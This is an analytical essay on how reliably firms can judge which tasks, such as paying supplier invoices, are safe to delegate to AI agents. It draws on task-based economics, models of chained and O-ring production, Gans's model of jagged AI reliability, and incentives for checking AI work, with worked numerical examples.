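# How reliably firms can tell which tasks are safe to hand to autonomous agents

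## What it means for a task to be safe to hand over

An AI agent is a system that is given a goal and carries out the steps toward it using tools such as software, files and email. A firm that uses agents must first decide which work to leave to the agent alone and which to keep with people. Firms usually decide by asking whether the work consists of following rules or calls for judgment. Economists, ethnographers of office life, experimental psychologists and people who test AI systems have all gathered evidence on how well firms can make this decision.

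Paying supplier invoices looks like simple rule-following. A clerk in accounts payable, the department that pays what the company owes, compares each invoice with the purchase order, which records what the company agreed to buy, and the goods receipt, which records what arrived. If the three agree, the clerk pays. Accountants call this check a three-way match. *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported that 67% of finance teams use AI in accounts payable, though only 39% have built the operating model to use it at scale.

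If the goods receipt is missing, the clerk can't use the matching rule to decide whether to pay. The goods may never have arrived, the warehouse may not have logged them, or the order may have been for a service, which leaves no receipt. The clerk might ring the warehouse, remember that this supplier always ships in two lots, or pay anyway because the supplier will otherwise stop deliveries on Friday. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman watched clerks piece together an invoice's history in much this way. Missing receipts are common enough that a catalogue of business agents in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes one agent just for them. Invoices can be hard to match even when the paperwork is complete. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) lists supplier names that vary between documents, payments split across periods,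 and invoice dates that don't line up with payment records.

### The terms

A task is a unit of work that recurs, such as paying supplier invoices. A case is one instance of a task, such as paying the invoice that arrived this morning. Economists call a task routine if someone could write down all of its steps as rules. Judgment means deciding what to do when the rules give no answer, conflict, or would lead to a bad result. It often draws on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully state. For example, a clerk uses tacit knowledge when she suspects a bill is wrong before finding the reason.

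An exception is a case that the standard procedure does not settle. Offices that automate their paperwork usually track the share of cases that are exceptions. Some exceptions, called flagged exceptions, do little harm because the system detects them and passes them to a person. A silent error is a wrongly handled case that nothing in the system marks as wrong.

*TRACE* (2026) gives the example of an agent that receives a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. The agent follows the company's written procedure, which sends anything under $50,000 down the standard route. Nobody has updated the procedure to reflect a new policy that the procurement department must review every invoice over $25,000. A field in the supplier's database entry flags its invoices for procurement review, and the purchase order lists procurement's approval as pending. But the procedure doesn't tell the agent to check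 the supplier field, so the agent ignores it, finds that the amounts agree, and treats the three-way match as complete. The agent follows the written rules at every step and still gets the wrong result, and a manager who looked only at its log would see an ordinary invoice.

### Safety as a comparison of costs

"Safe" cannot mean free of error, since clerks make mistakes too. A more useful meaning is that the firm comes out ahead by handing the work over. Let S be what the firm saves on each case by using the agent, and C the cost of checking the agent's work. Let p be the chance that the agent makes an error, d the chance that someone or something catches the error before it does harm, and L the loss if nobody does. The firm should delegate when

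S > C + p(1 − d)L.

Strictly, p should count only the errors that a clerk would not have made as well.

Suppose an agent saves $8 of a clerk's time per invoice but gets 2 invoices in 100 wrong. A quick check costs $1 per invoice, and each error it misses costs $1,000. If the check catches nine errors in ten, the expected loss per invoice is 0.02 × 0.1 × $1,000, or $2. Adding the $1 check brings the total to $3, well under the $8 saved, so the firm should delegate. If the check catches only half of the errors, the expected loss rises to $10, and the firm should keep the work even though the agent's error rate is the same.

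Rearranging the inequality gives the highest error rate the firm can tolerate, (S − C) / ((1 − d)L). That rate is 1.4% with the weak check and 7% with the strong one, so the strong check lets the firm use an agent that makes errors five times as often. Reversibility also raises the tolerable error rate, because it lowers L. If the firm can claw back a mistaken payment at a cost of $200, the total falls back to $3 even with the weak check.

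A firm that asks only how good the agent is therefore considers just one of several terms. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists verifiability and reversibility among the traits of a task that should govern how anyone delegates it. The paper contrasts reversible actions, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry, with sending an email outside the company or deleting the database. It also notes that close monitoring of high-stakes work can cost so much that using a human becomes cheaper, which in the terms used here means that C alone is at least as large as S.

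*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) sets out a formal model of the same decision, in which light checks catch obvious errors and deeper checks need recomputation, outside sources or an expert's time. Raising d therefore raises C. The model also includes the cost of redoing the work when a check finds an error. If redoing one of the invoices above takes $8 of a clerk's time, this adds about 14 cents a case with the strong check. That is small enough to include in C, but for a legal brief or a month's accounts, the cost of redoing the work could be most of the total.

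Firms can also change L through system design, without improving the agent. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) describes an invoice agent for smaller companies that extracts data, compares documents, flags mismatches and prepares a payment proposal. It cannot release a payment above a set threshold or alter supplier records. An error in a proposal wastes a few minutes, provided the approver actually reads it.

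If a firm fills in the inequality with averages, multiplying the average error rate by the average loss will underestimate the expected loss when the agent tends to make mistakes on expensive cases. This is a realistic risk. The consulting invoice in *TRACE* went wrong because it was large enough for the new limit to apply, whereas a $4,000 invoice would have gone through correctly under the same outdated procedure.

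### Two ways to sort wrongly

A firm deciding which tasks to hand to agents can make two kinds of error, as a diagnostic test can. It can give an agent a task that is not safe to hand over (over-delegation), or keep with people a task that an agent could safely do (under-delegation).

A hypothetical firm has 100 tasks, of which 70 are safe to hand over. It correctly classifies 90% of the safe tasks and 90% of the unsafe ones.

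| | Delegated to the agent | Kept with people |
|---|---|---|
| 70 safe tasks | 63 | 7 |
| 30 unsafe tasks | 3 | 27 |

Suppose a firm judges 90 tasks in 100 correctly, and 63 of the 66 tasks it hands over are safe. If each safe task it delegates saves 1 unit of money and each unsafe one costs 50, the firm gains 63 and loses 150, which leaves it 87 worse off than if it had never used an agent. The savings would cover the loss from only one unsafe task.

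A more cautious firm can do better even if it sorts more tasks wrongly. Suppose it delegates only 49 of the 70 safe tasks, but also only 2% of the unsafe ones, an average of 0.6 tasks. It sorts about 22 tasks in 100 wrongly, more than twice as many as before, yet it gains 19. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a firm sorts well enough.

This result depends mostly on the loss of 50 for each unsafe task handed over. If the loss were 5, the original firm would gain 48. The mix of tasks also matters. If 90 of the 100 tasks were safe, the same 90% accuracy and the same loss of 50 would leave the firm 31 ahead. A firm therefore needs some idea of how many of its tasks are unsafe before it can tell whether its sorting is good enough, but that number is what it is trying to find out.

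*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that combine people and AI, describes both over-delegation and under-delegation as invisible until their consequences surface. That seems right for over-delegation, since an undetected error may sit in the accounts until an auditor finds it or a supplier complains. Under-delegation is arguably harder to see, because it may never have a consequence that anyone could notice. A clerk keeps doing the work, and nobody runs the agent alongside to see what it would have done.

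### Occupations, tasks and cases

A firm deciding what to hand over may get different answers depending on whether it asks about an occupation, a task, or a single instance of a task. For example, it can ask whether an agent could replace an accounts-payable clerk, pay supplier invoices (one of the clerk's several tasks), or pay one particular invoice.

Occupations are a coarse unit for deciding what to hand over because the tasks inside them differ so much. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often coding agents finished its researchers' assignments without human help from August to October 2026. The estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. A single judgment about the whole job of AI researcher would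 therefore be wrong about one of these tasks.

The cases within a single task vary in the same way. Suppose an agent handles 100 invoices. It gets the 95 ordinary ones right, saving $8 on each, and the five odd ones wrong, losing $1,000 on each. The firm saves $760 but loses $5,000, so paying invoices is unsafe to hand over as a whole. The 95 ordinary invoices are still safe to hand over, and a firm that could pull out the other five would keep the full $760. If it pulled out only four, it would lose $240 overall.

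Sorting by case helps only if a check reliably identifies the unusual cases, and a person has to decide in advance what that check will look for. The customer-service agent in *The Integrator Advantage* must pass a message to a person if it contains a complaint, a legal threat or a request for personal data, among other triggers, or if the agent's uncertainty exceeds a set level. Such a list covers only the exceptions its writer thought of. The company in *TRACE* also sorted cases, by invoice size, but it used the wrong number.

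### What agents can do, and the assumption under test

As of late 2026, agents can do a good deal of real office work, but their performance is uneven. In October the research group Epoch AI tested leading models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards required of a human employee. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. It had dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Agents are improving quickly. OpenAI estimates that they finished 46% of its two-to-four-hour research assignments unaided in October, up from 23% in March, although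 its researchers may have changed what they assign.

An agent can have a high average score without having a low p. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 160 accounting tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. The leading model met 56.4% of the graders' criteria, but no model fully completed more than 2.6% of the tasks in all eight attempts. The best model fully completed 21.5% of them at least once in eight attempts. These results are from July, and stronger models have come out since, but a firm that pays invoices every day needs an agent that performs consistently across repeated attempts.

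Hong and colleagues also report that the models did better on clearly defined work than on work that calls for judgment, as the usual sorting rule would predict. Bara turns the rule into a formal procedure in which a team rates each task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the output, how bad an error would be, and how well the AI has done on that type of task so far. In the inequality, ease of verification corresponds to C and d, the severity of an error to L, and the track record to p. How well defined the task is has no term of its own but is used to forecast p, because an agent is expected to make few errors where the inputs and the output are clear. Bara leaves field trials to future work.

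The assumption under test is that a firm can, in advance, cleanly separate the work people do by following rules from the work that needs judgment, and so can safely delegate the rule-following part. It could fail because a single task mixes the two, as happens when a goods receipt goes missing. It could also fail because the written rules differ from the ones people actually work by.

In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), AI models build an agent that must decide which supplier invoices a person should stop and review. The models are not given the decision rule, and the sample material contains no examples of several types of fault. They have to get the rule by questioning a stakeholder who knows how the work should be done. If some of that person's knowledge is tacit, questioning will not bring all of it out.

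## What task-based economics says about rules and judgment

Economists formalized the distinction between rule-following and judgment while studying wages. American firms that adopted computers also employed more college graduates, and critics complained that economists had named this pattern without explaining it. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) tried to explain it in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* by dividing jobs into tasks and asking which ones a computer can perform.

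### The routine-task model

Autor and colleagues count a task as routine only if a machine can follow the written rules for doing it. They also separate manual work from work with information, and predict how computers will affect each of the four resulting kinds of task.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service: computers replace workers | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing people: computers make workers more productive |
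| Manual | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace workers | Cleaning, truck driving: computers have little effect |

In the model, a firm makes its output Q from routine labour L_R, computers C and non-routine labour L_N:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine work. The equation adds computers to routine labour because either can do the same work. No firm will therefore pay more for a unit of routine labour than for the computing power that replaces it. As computers get cheaper, the routine wage falls with their price and some workers move to non-routine tasks. Firms use more routine input than before, with computers supplying all the increase, and this makes each hour of non-routine labour worth more. The falling price alone causes these changes, even if computers become no more capable.

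The equation also assumes that someone has already separated the two kinds of work. Autor and colleagues list responding to discrepancies among the problem-solving tasks that computers make more valuable. In their scheme, the three-way match is routine and chasing a missing goods receipt is non-routine, which seems right. But the same invoice can require both, and the equation includes no cost for noticing when the first turns into the second.

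To test the model, Autor and colleagues scored occupations using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which US Department of Labor examiners observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. They chose five scales as stand-ins for their categories. Mathematical reasoning stood for non-routine analytic work, and responsibility for directing and planning stood for non-routine work with people. They measured routine cognitive work by how precisely a worker must meet set limits, tolerances or standards. Finger dexterity stood for routine manual work, and coordination of eye, hand and foot stood for non-routine manual work.

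None of these scales measures whether anyone could write down the rules for a job. The department's examples for the limits-and-standards scale include copying data from office records on a billing machine, and preparing and verifying voter lists. A programmer could presumably automate most of the copying. Verifying a voter list may mean deciding what to do about someone who has moved or whose name appears twice, and the score doesn't reflect how often such decisions arise. Autor and colleagues accept that the scales are imprecise and that the choice among them matters. When they pooled several related scales, the link between computer use and falling routine cognitive work was statistically significant only in the 1990s.

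The broad pattern still fits the model. Between 1970 and 1998, the average American job fell 8.7 percentile points on the routine cognitive scale, measured against the jobs of 1960, and rose 11.5 points on the scale for directing and planning. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest. Autor and colleagues estimate that these shifts can explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers over the period. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. In 1976 a government handbook described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers. The 2000 edition described many of them as training new staff and doing research on the internet.

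### What a programmer can write down

Under this definition, whether a task is routine depends partly on the state of programming. Most adults find it easy to drive through city traffic and read the handwriting on a cheque, but Autor and colleagues classed both tasks as non-routine because nobody could yet describe the necessary visual skills as rules. They mentioned that engineers were developing pattern-recognition software, but thought it had played little part in the computer revolution up to then. Machines can now do both tasks, though the tasks themselves have hardly changed.

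A firm can also make a task routine by changing the workplace. Autor and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon's 1960 remark that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. If a company makes its suppliers submit invoices on an electronic form that rejects invalid order numbers, matching invoices to orders becomes more routine without any advance in AI.

Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, explained that before a computer can do a task, a programmer has to understand every step and write a program that reproduces the steps exactly. People can crack an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognise a bird from a glimpse or write a persuasive paragraph, but they can't give the programmer a procedure for any of these. Autor calls this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we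 can tell".

Autor classes bookkeeping and clerical work as work that computers can do, because their core tasks follow "precise, well-understood procedures". He cites the decline in clerical employment, which is good evidence that computers took over much of what clerks did but doesn't establish that the procedures covered everything they did. A firm could computerise nine tenths of a clerical department and still need the remaining clerks for cases the procedures left out.

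Engineers get around the paradox by training machines on human examples. Autor says these machines infer the rules that people apply without explicitly understanding them. A firm can therefore no longer find the limits of automation by asking what someone could write down. Machines can learn many tasks that have no written rules, as they did with reading handwriting. A complete set of written rules is also weaker evidence that a task is safe to automate than it used to be, because a trained machine follows whatever patterns fitted its examples, and these may differ from the rules.

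Suppose a firm trains a model on ten years of a clerk's invoice approvals. She phoned the warehouse before approving some of the invoices without receipts, but she never logged the calls, so the model may learn that invoices without receipts are usually fine. A conventional program with no rule for a missing receipt will often stop or reject the invoice, which flags the problem. A trained model can usually produce an answer for any invoice, including kinds that were rare or absent in its examples, so the same gap is more likely to cause a silent error.

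*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which a larger stock of data lets machines do more tasks and makes them more productive at the tasks they already do. In some versions of the model, machines eventually take over every task, but they are always slow to take over the last ones. Something similar could happen within a single task, since a firm collects examples of ordinary invoices much faster than examples of unusual ones.

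### Prediction and judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, instead divide work into prediction and judgment. They argue that recent advances in AI are all advances in prediction, by which they mean using known information to generate new information. A decision also requires judgment, which they define narrowly as working out what each action is worth in each situation that might arise. For example, a machine might predict that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant. To decide on a biopsy, someone still has to work out how bad it would be to cut into a patient whose mass is benign, or to send home one whose mass is malignant.

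A person chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world θ, and the payoff is u(x, θ). Prediction narrows down θ. Standard decision theory takes u as known, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that a person must discover it for each combination of action and state, which takes time and effort. In their model, prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment isn't too difficult, since there is little point in working out what to do in a situation that nobody can recognise.

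If a firm can work out the cost of each possible mistake beforehand, it can hand over the whole decision. Suppose an invoice has no goods receipt. Paying for goods that never came would cost the firm $1,000, and holding up payment for goods that did come would cost $100 in late fees and bad feeling. The firm should pay if the chance that the goods arrived is above 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. Once someone has worked out the two costs, the judgment becomes a rule, and a machine that predicts arrivals well can handle these invoices alone.

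Now suppose the supplier has threatened to stop deliveries on Friday, which would halt a production line and cost $20,000. The firm should then pay if the chance of arrival is above about 5%. A machine that correctly puts the chance at 60% will still hold the payment under the first rule, and the line will stop, because nobody had worked out the payoffs for this case.

The firm should probably add a rule for threatened deliveries. But if ten yes-or-no circumstances can each affect the costs, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and nobody will think through them all. Most invoices fall into a handful of these combinations, so a firm can specify its judgment in advance for most invoices while covering only a small share of the possible combinations. Payoffs also change. The $100 cost of delay might be accurate only until the supplier finds other customers.

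Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can exercise judgment. They thought this reasonable because AI had no way of working out what people value, except in simple experiments in closed settings. The assumption looks weaker now because a machine can try to predict what an experienced clerk would decide, using her past decisions or the vast amount of text in which people explain their choices. If an agent has information that a firm's production line might stop, it may well predict correctly that the firm would rather risk $1,000 than let that happen. Its predictions will probably be worse when the answer depends on something particular to the firm that nobody has recorded.

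A firm may sensibly delegate a task even when the machine's judgment is worse. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) show in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that people will hand some decisions to machines even though human input would have improved them. The inequality for safe delegation also allows for this. So the fact that a firm leaves a task to an agent doesn't show that the task needed no judgment.

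### Steps that depend on their neighbours

So far, we have considered each task or decision separately. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps, all of which the firm must complete. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. The firm can also let AI run several consecutive steps, with each step feeding the next and a person checking only the last one. Demirer and colleagues call this an AI chain.

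If an attempt fails, the person runs the chain again. Let t be the time it takes to prompt the AI and check the last step, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the chances that the AI gets each step right. If failures are independent, the expected time is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

For example, a clerk working by hand might take 6 minutes to enter an invoice, 2 to match it and 6 to draft the payment. With AI, prompting and checking take 2 minutes per attempt, whichever step the AI finishes on. The AI succeeds 95% of the time at entering and drafting, and 90% of the time at matching. Taken alone, matching should stay with the clerk, because prompting and checking the AI would take an average of 2/0.9, or about 2.2, minutes per success, compared with her 2.

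| Arrangement | Clerk's expected minutes |
|---|---|
| Clerk does everything | 14.0 |
| AI enters and drafts, clerk matches | 6.2 |
| AI runs all three steps as a chain | 2.5 |

Giving matching to the AI adds 0.2 minutes if the clerk does the steps on either side. If the AI does those steps, giving it matching as well saves 3.7 minutes, because the clerk no longer matches anything and checks once instead of twice. A firm that compared the clerk with the AI one step at a time would leave matching with the clerk, even if it measured both perfectly.

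These figures rest on the model's assumption that the person at the end recognises every failure. Suppose instead that the clerk catches nine errors in ten whenever she checks, makes no mistakes of her own, and costs 60 cents a minute. About 1.0% of payments then go out wrong if she does the matching, and 2.3% if the AI runs the whole chain. Letting the AI run the whole chain is still cheapest if a wrong payment costs less than about $190. Between $190 and $450, it is cheapest to use AI for entering and drafting but leave matching to the clerk. Above $450, it is cheapest for her to do everything by hand.

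The clerk probably catches fewer than nine in ten errors in the chain, because she sees only a draft payment, which may look the same whether or not the AI matched the invoice correctly. If she catches only half of the errors from the first two steps, 8.6% of payments go out wrong, and the chain is cheapest only when a wrong payment costs less than about $30. The AI matches invoices as accurately as before, but the risk is higher because nobody checks the match before the AI builds on it.

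The order of the steps can matter even when their difficulty stays the same. Demirer and colleagues describe a job in which each step takes 5 units of time to do by hand, or 1 to check if the AI does it. The AI always succeeds at the easy half of the steps and succeeds one time in ten at the hard half. With ten steps, the fastest way to divide the work between a person and the AI takes 30 units if easy and hard steps alternate, but 26 if the easy ones come first, because the AI can then run them as one chain that needs only one check.

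Better AI can also change the best arrangement abruptly. In another example, a short, difficult step that needs a skilled worker comes before a long, easy one. As the AI improves, the firm at first uses it only for the easy step, and costs fall slowly. Once the AI gets the difficult step right even about 21% of the time, the cheapest arrangement is to have it do both steps in sequence and have one low-skilled worker check the result. The worker must then reject around five bad results for every good one. This works only if a worker who can't do the difficult step can reliably tell when the AI has got it wrong. Such a worker may be able to tell whether a program runs or crashes, but seems unlikely to spot the errors in a tax opinion.

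Demirer and colleagues also looked for chains in data on how people use AI across occupations. They found that the steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other, and that similar steps were more likely to go to AI in occupations where AI did the neighbouring steps. These findings fit the theory, but the evidence is indirect because a language model supplied the order of the steps and nobody observed the work. Firms also can't infer from this pattern whether chaining is safe, since people may hand over a neighbouring step for convenience, without considering what they will no longer see.

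### Tasks whose qualities multiply

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, also model tasks that depend on each other. Economists use "O-ring" to describe production in which one failed part ruins the whole, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In their model, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines haven't taken over.

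Suppose a clerk splits her day between two tasks and does each at a quality of 0.90. The two qualities multiply, so her overall quality is 0.81. A machine then takes over one task at 0.88. If she spends the freed time on the other task and raises it to 0.97, overall quality rises to 0.85. If the firm cuts her hours instead and the other task stays at 0.90, overall quality falls to 0.79. The firm therefore can't decide whether to use the machine by testing the machine alone, because the answer depends on what the firm does with the clerk's time.

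A firm that rejected a machine because it was worse than a clerk would be under-delegating. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that deciding task by task is incomplete, because automating one task changes the return to automating others, and that firms may need to automate several tasks together or none. When the qualities of the steps multiply, a weak step also lowers total quality by more as the other steps improve. Raising one step from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.045 to total quality if the rest of the process works half the time, and 0.09 if it works perfectly.

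### What the task model can explain

Much of this criticism judges the routine-task model by a purpose that Autor, Levy and Murnane didn't have. They wanted to explain the demand for educated workers across an economy over four decades. Their explanation requires that computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in non-routine ones, and that the two kinds of task be imperfect substitutes. It doesn't require every task to be classified correctly, or a machine to handle every case within a task. They point out that cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions without being able to verify a signature.

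Their first statistical test compared 140 industries. Those with a routine share of work 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked about 19 percentile points higher in computer use by 1997. The estimate is almost four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the routine share accounts for only 10% of the variation between industries. That is enough to support a theory about the whole economy, where many errors in classifying tasks will average out, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether one task can run unattended. A firm that loses 50 times as much from a bad delegation as it gains from a good one can't rely on its errors averaging out.

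The labour-market data also describe firms after they had adjusted. A company might automate its billing, find that one bill in thirty needs a person, and keep two clerks to handle those bills. The statistics would then show a fall in routine labour, as the model predicts, but the company would have had to discover the exceptions for itself.

The pattern has changed even across the whole economy. Autor reported that middle-skill occupations, such as office and production work, fell from 60% of US employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012, while jobs at the top and bottom grew faster. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that this polarisation had ended, with employment falling in low-paid as well as middle-paid occupations and growing in highly paid ones. This doesn't refute the 2003 model, which was based on computers that needed explicit instructions for every step.

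## Economic models of delegating without knowing where the agent fails

In the models of AI chains and O-ring production, the firm knows how often the AI succeeds at each step. Most firms know less. A manager may know that an agent handles 95% of invoices correctly but not which ones it gets wrong. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, works out what a user who knows only an AI's average success rate should do. AI is "jagged" when it does well at one task and badly at another that looks similar. The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a study of management consultants who were given AI.

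### Known points and the gaps between them

Gans places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number, such as the amount to pay on an invoice. The correct answer drifts up and down at random along the line, so neighbouring tasks usually have similar answers, but distant ones may not.

The AI knows the correct answer at scattered points. For a task between two known points, it draws a straight line from one known answer to the other and reads off a guess. No better guess is possible with that information. If the gap between the known points has length X, and the task lies a distance a from one end, the expected squared error is

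a(X − a) / X.

The error is zero at the known points and reaches its maximum of X/4 halfway between them. Over the whole gap, a averages X/2 and a²/X averages X/3, so the error averages X/2 − X/3 = X/6. A gap four times as long therefore has four times the average error.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge, with planks that sag more on longer spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If the walker can tolerate an average of only 6, the engineer would wrongly judge the bridge safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A randomly chosen spot on the bridge is more likely to fall in a long span than a short one because long spans cover more of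 the bridge.

The same reasoning gives the general result. Tasks fall into gaps in proportion to their length, so the average gap that a user meets is the average of X² divided by the average of X. Gans scatters the known points at random, with an average of λ points per unit of the line. Gaps then average 1/λ in length, and their squares average 2/λ², so the user meets gaps with an average length of 2/λ. Dividing by 6 gives the errors:

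average error per gap = 1/(6λ)

average error per task = 1/(3λ).

Because the points are scattered randomly, the user encounters twice the error calculated by averaging over gaps. For other arrangements the factor is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. The factor is 1 for evenly spaced points and 1.36 for the bridge.

### Adopting the agent blind

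Gans models the decision to use AI by giving the user a payoff of 1 − error/q for each task the AI does and 0 for each task done another way. A perfect answer is worth 1, and q is the largest error at which using the AI still breaks even. A firm has a high q if the AI's mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. A user who can't tell which tasks the AI does well should adopt it only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

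A manager who relies on a benchmark that gives every gap equal weight will adopt the agent too early, as soon as q reaches 1/(6λ). Suppose there is one known point for every 6 units of the line. The benchmark correctly shows an average error of 1 across gaps, but staff who complain are also right, because the average error across their tasks is 2. If q is 1.5, the manager expects to gain 0.33 per task but instead loses 0.33.

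Gans represents scaling, or training an AI with more data and computing power, as adding known points. Doubling the pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer spans, and the average span underfoot is still 36% above the engineer's average. Gans concludes that scaling lowers error without removing unevenness, and suggests that this helps explain why surprising failures persist as benchmark scores rise.

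That explanation is only partly convincing, because the remaining unevenness is relative. After the doubling, no span is longer than 4 metres, so a walker who can tolerate 6 can cross the whole bridge. The same happens with random gaps. When a blind user just breaks even, 38% of tasks exceed the tolerable error under Gans's formula. Doubling the density of known points, λ, cuts that share to 12%, and quadrupling it cuts the share to about 1%. If the stakes stay fixed, bad surprises should quickly become rare. They will stay common if the firm responds to a better agent by giving it riskier work, since doubling λ while halving q leaves the share at 38%.

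Where developers add the points also matters. Take a 10-metre bridge with one 8-metre span and one 2-metre span. Adding a pylon in the middle of the 8-metre span lowers the average span underfoot from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, but adding it in the middle of the 2-metre span lowers that average only to 6.6. The engineer's average falls from 5 to 3.3 metres either way, so a developer whose customers look only at that figure has no reason to fix the long span first.

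### Seeing where the agent is reliable

A user who knows the AI's expected error on each task can delegate the tasks where that error is below q and hold back the rest. The table shows the average payoff per task, calculated from Gans's formulas, with a perfect answer worth 1.

| Density of known points | AI does every task | User sees local reliability | Share of tasks handed over | Advantage over the best blind choice |
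|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the break-even level | −1.00 | 0.18 | 35% | 0.18 |
| Break-even level | 0.00 | 0.34 | 62% | 0.34 |
| Twice the break-even level | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% | 0.05 |

An agent that is far too unreliable to use without knowing where it fails can still be worth having if the user knows when not to use it. This is the theoretical argument for deciding what to delegate case by case instead of by task.

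The last column also gives the most that a firm should pay, per task, for a check that reveals how reliable the agent is on that task. Such a check is most valuable when the agent is close to break-even. If a perfect answer saves the firm $8, the check is worth up to about $2.70 at the break-even density of known points, but only about 40 cents at twice that density. At half that density it is worth about $1.40, because the firm could decline to use the agent.

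### Learning the map, and failing to update it

Users rarely get a reliable error estimate with each answer, so they have to learn from experience where the AI can be trusted. Gans models a user who believes that similar tasks have similar reliability and who always checks the AI's work on the task whose reliability she is least sure of. After enough checks, her uncertainty about any task's reliability is at most proportional to γ/t, where t is the number of checks and γ measures how much t checks could reveal about the AI's reliability across all tasks.

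How fast this bound falls depends on how many ways tasks can differ. In a version where reliability varies sharply between similar tasks, halving the bound takes about 4 times as many checks if tasks differ in one respect, but about 64 times as many if they differ in five. The bound is a ceiling on the remaining uncertainty, so it proves that a systematic user learns at least this fast. It does not rule out faster learning, although Gans calls it a speed limit on mastery. Slow learning is still plausible, because invoices vary in so many ways that a clerk will never check most of the combinations. She should learn much faster in a narrow workflow with standard forms.

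Cautious users may also fail to benefit when the AI improves. Suppose a firm finds that its agent mishandles foreign-currency invoices and assigns them to a clerk. If the vendor later fixes the fault, the firm won't learn of it, because it sees the agent's results only for domestic invoices, which the agent already handled well. The clerk therefore keeps doing the foreign-currency ones. Gans proves that an improvement has no effect on such a user if it is too far from the tasks she already delegates for her to learn about it from their results. This holds until she tries a task near the improvement, which she may never do. An improvement close to what she already delegates can lead her to delegate more, because good results there make her more willing to try similar tasks.

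This trap explains how under-delegation can last for years without anyone making a new mistake. It assumes that users get feedback only from work they hand over. But a firm can often get feedback without handing over live work, by running the updated agent on last year's foreign-currency invoices, for which it already knows the right answers. Someone has to spend time comparing the results, but no supplier receives a wrong payment.

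### Over-delegating with correct beliefs

In the models so far, the person who decides whether to delegate also bears the cost of errors. In a company, a worker may make that decision while the company bears most of the loss. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models this situation. The worker chooses whether to hand a job to the AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the job herself.

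In the paper's main numerical example, the AI gets 65% of jobs right and the worker gets 75% right. Getting a job right rather than wrong is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the firm. Suppose that doing the job by hand takes her 2 units of effort, of which the firm bears 30%, for instance through pay. If she hands the job to the AI and doesn't check the result, the chance of success falls by 10 percentage points. She loses 1.4 units from the lower chance of success but saves 2 in effort, a net gain of 0.6, so delegating is her best choice even though she knows exactly how unreliable the AI is. The firm loses 2.6 units and saves 0.6, a net loss of 2.

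The outcome depends on how good the worker is at checking. Each row of the table shows her best choice, with gains measured against doing the job by hand.

| Share of AI errors she would catch at full effort | Her best choice | Chance the job is right | Her gain | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Delegate without checking | 65% | 0.6 | −2.0 |
| 38% | Delegate with some checking | 72% | 0.8 | −0.5 |
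| 67% | Delegate with more checking | 80% | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The best checker and the AI together do better than either alone. The middling checker checks less than the firm would want because she weighs her effort against her own stake in the result. Checking at full effort would leave her less than 0.1 units worse off and the firm about 0.2 better off than with manual work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* considers paying workers for checking. At the paper's rate of 0.2 per unit of effort, the middling checker would increase her effort by almost half, and the firm's loss, including the payments, would shrink from 0.5 to 0.2. But the firm has to be able to observe the effort, and a worker paid for opening the supporting documents may not read them.

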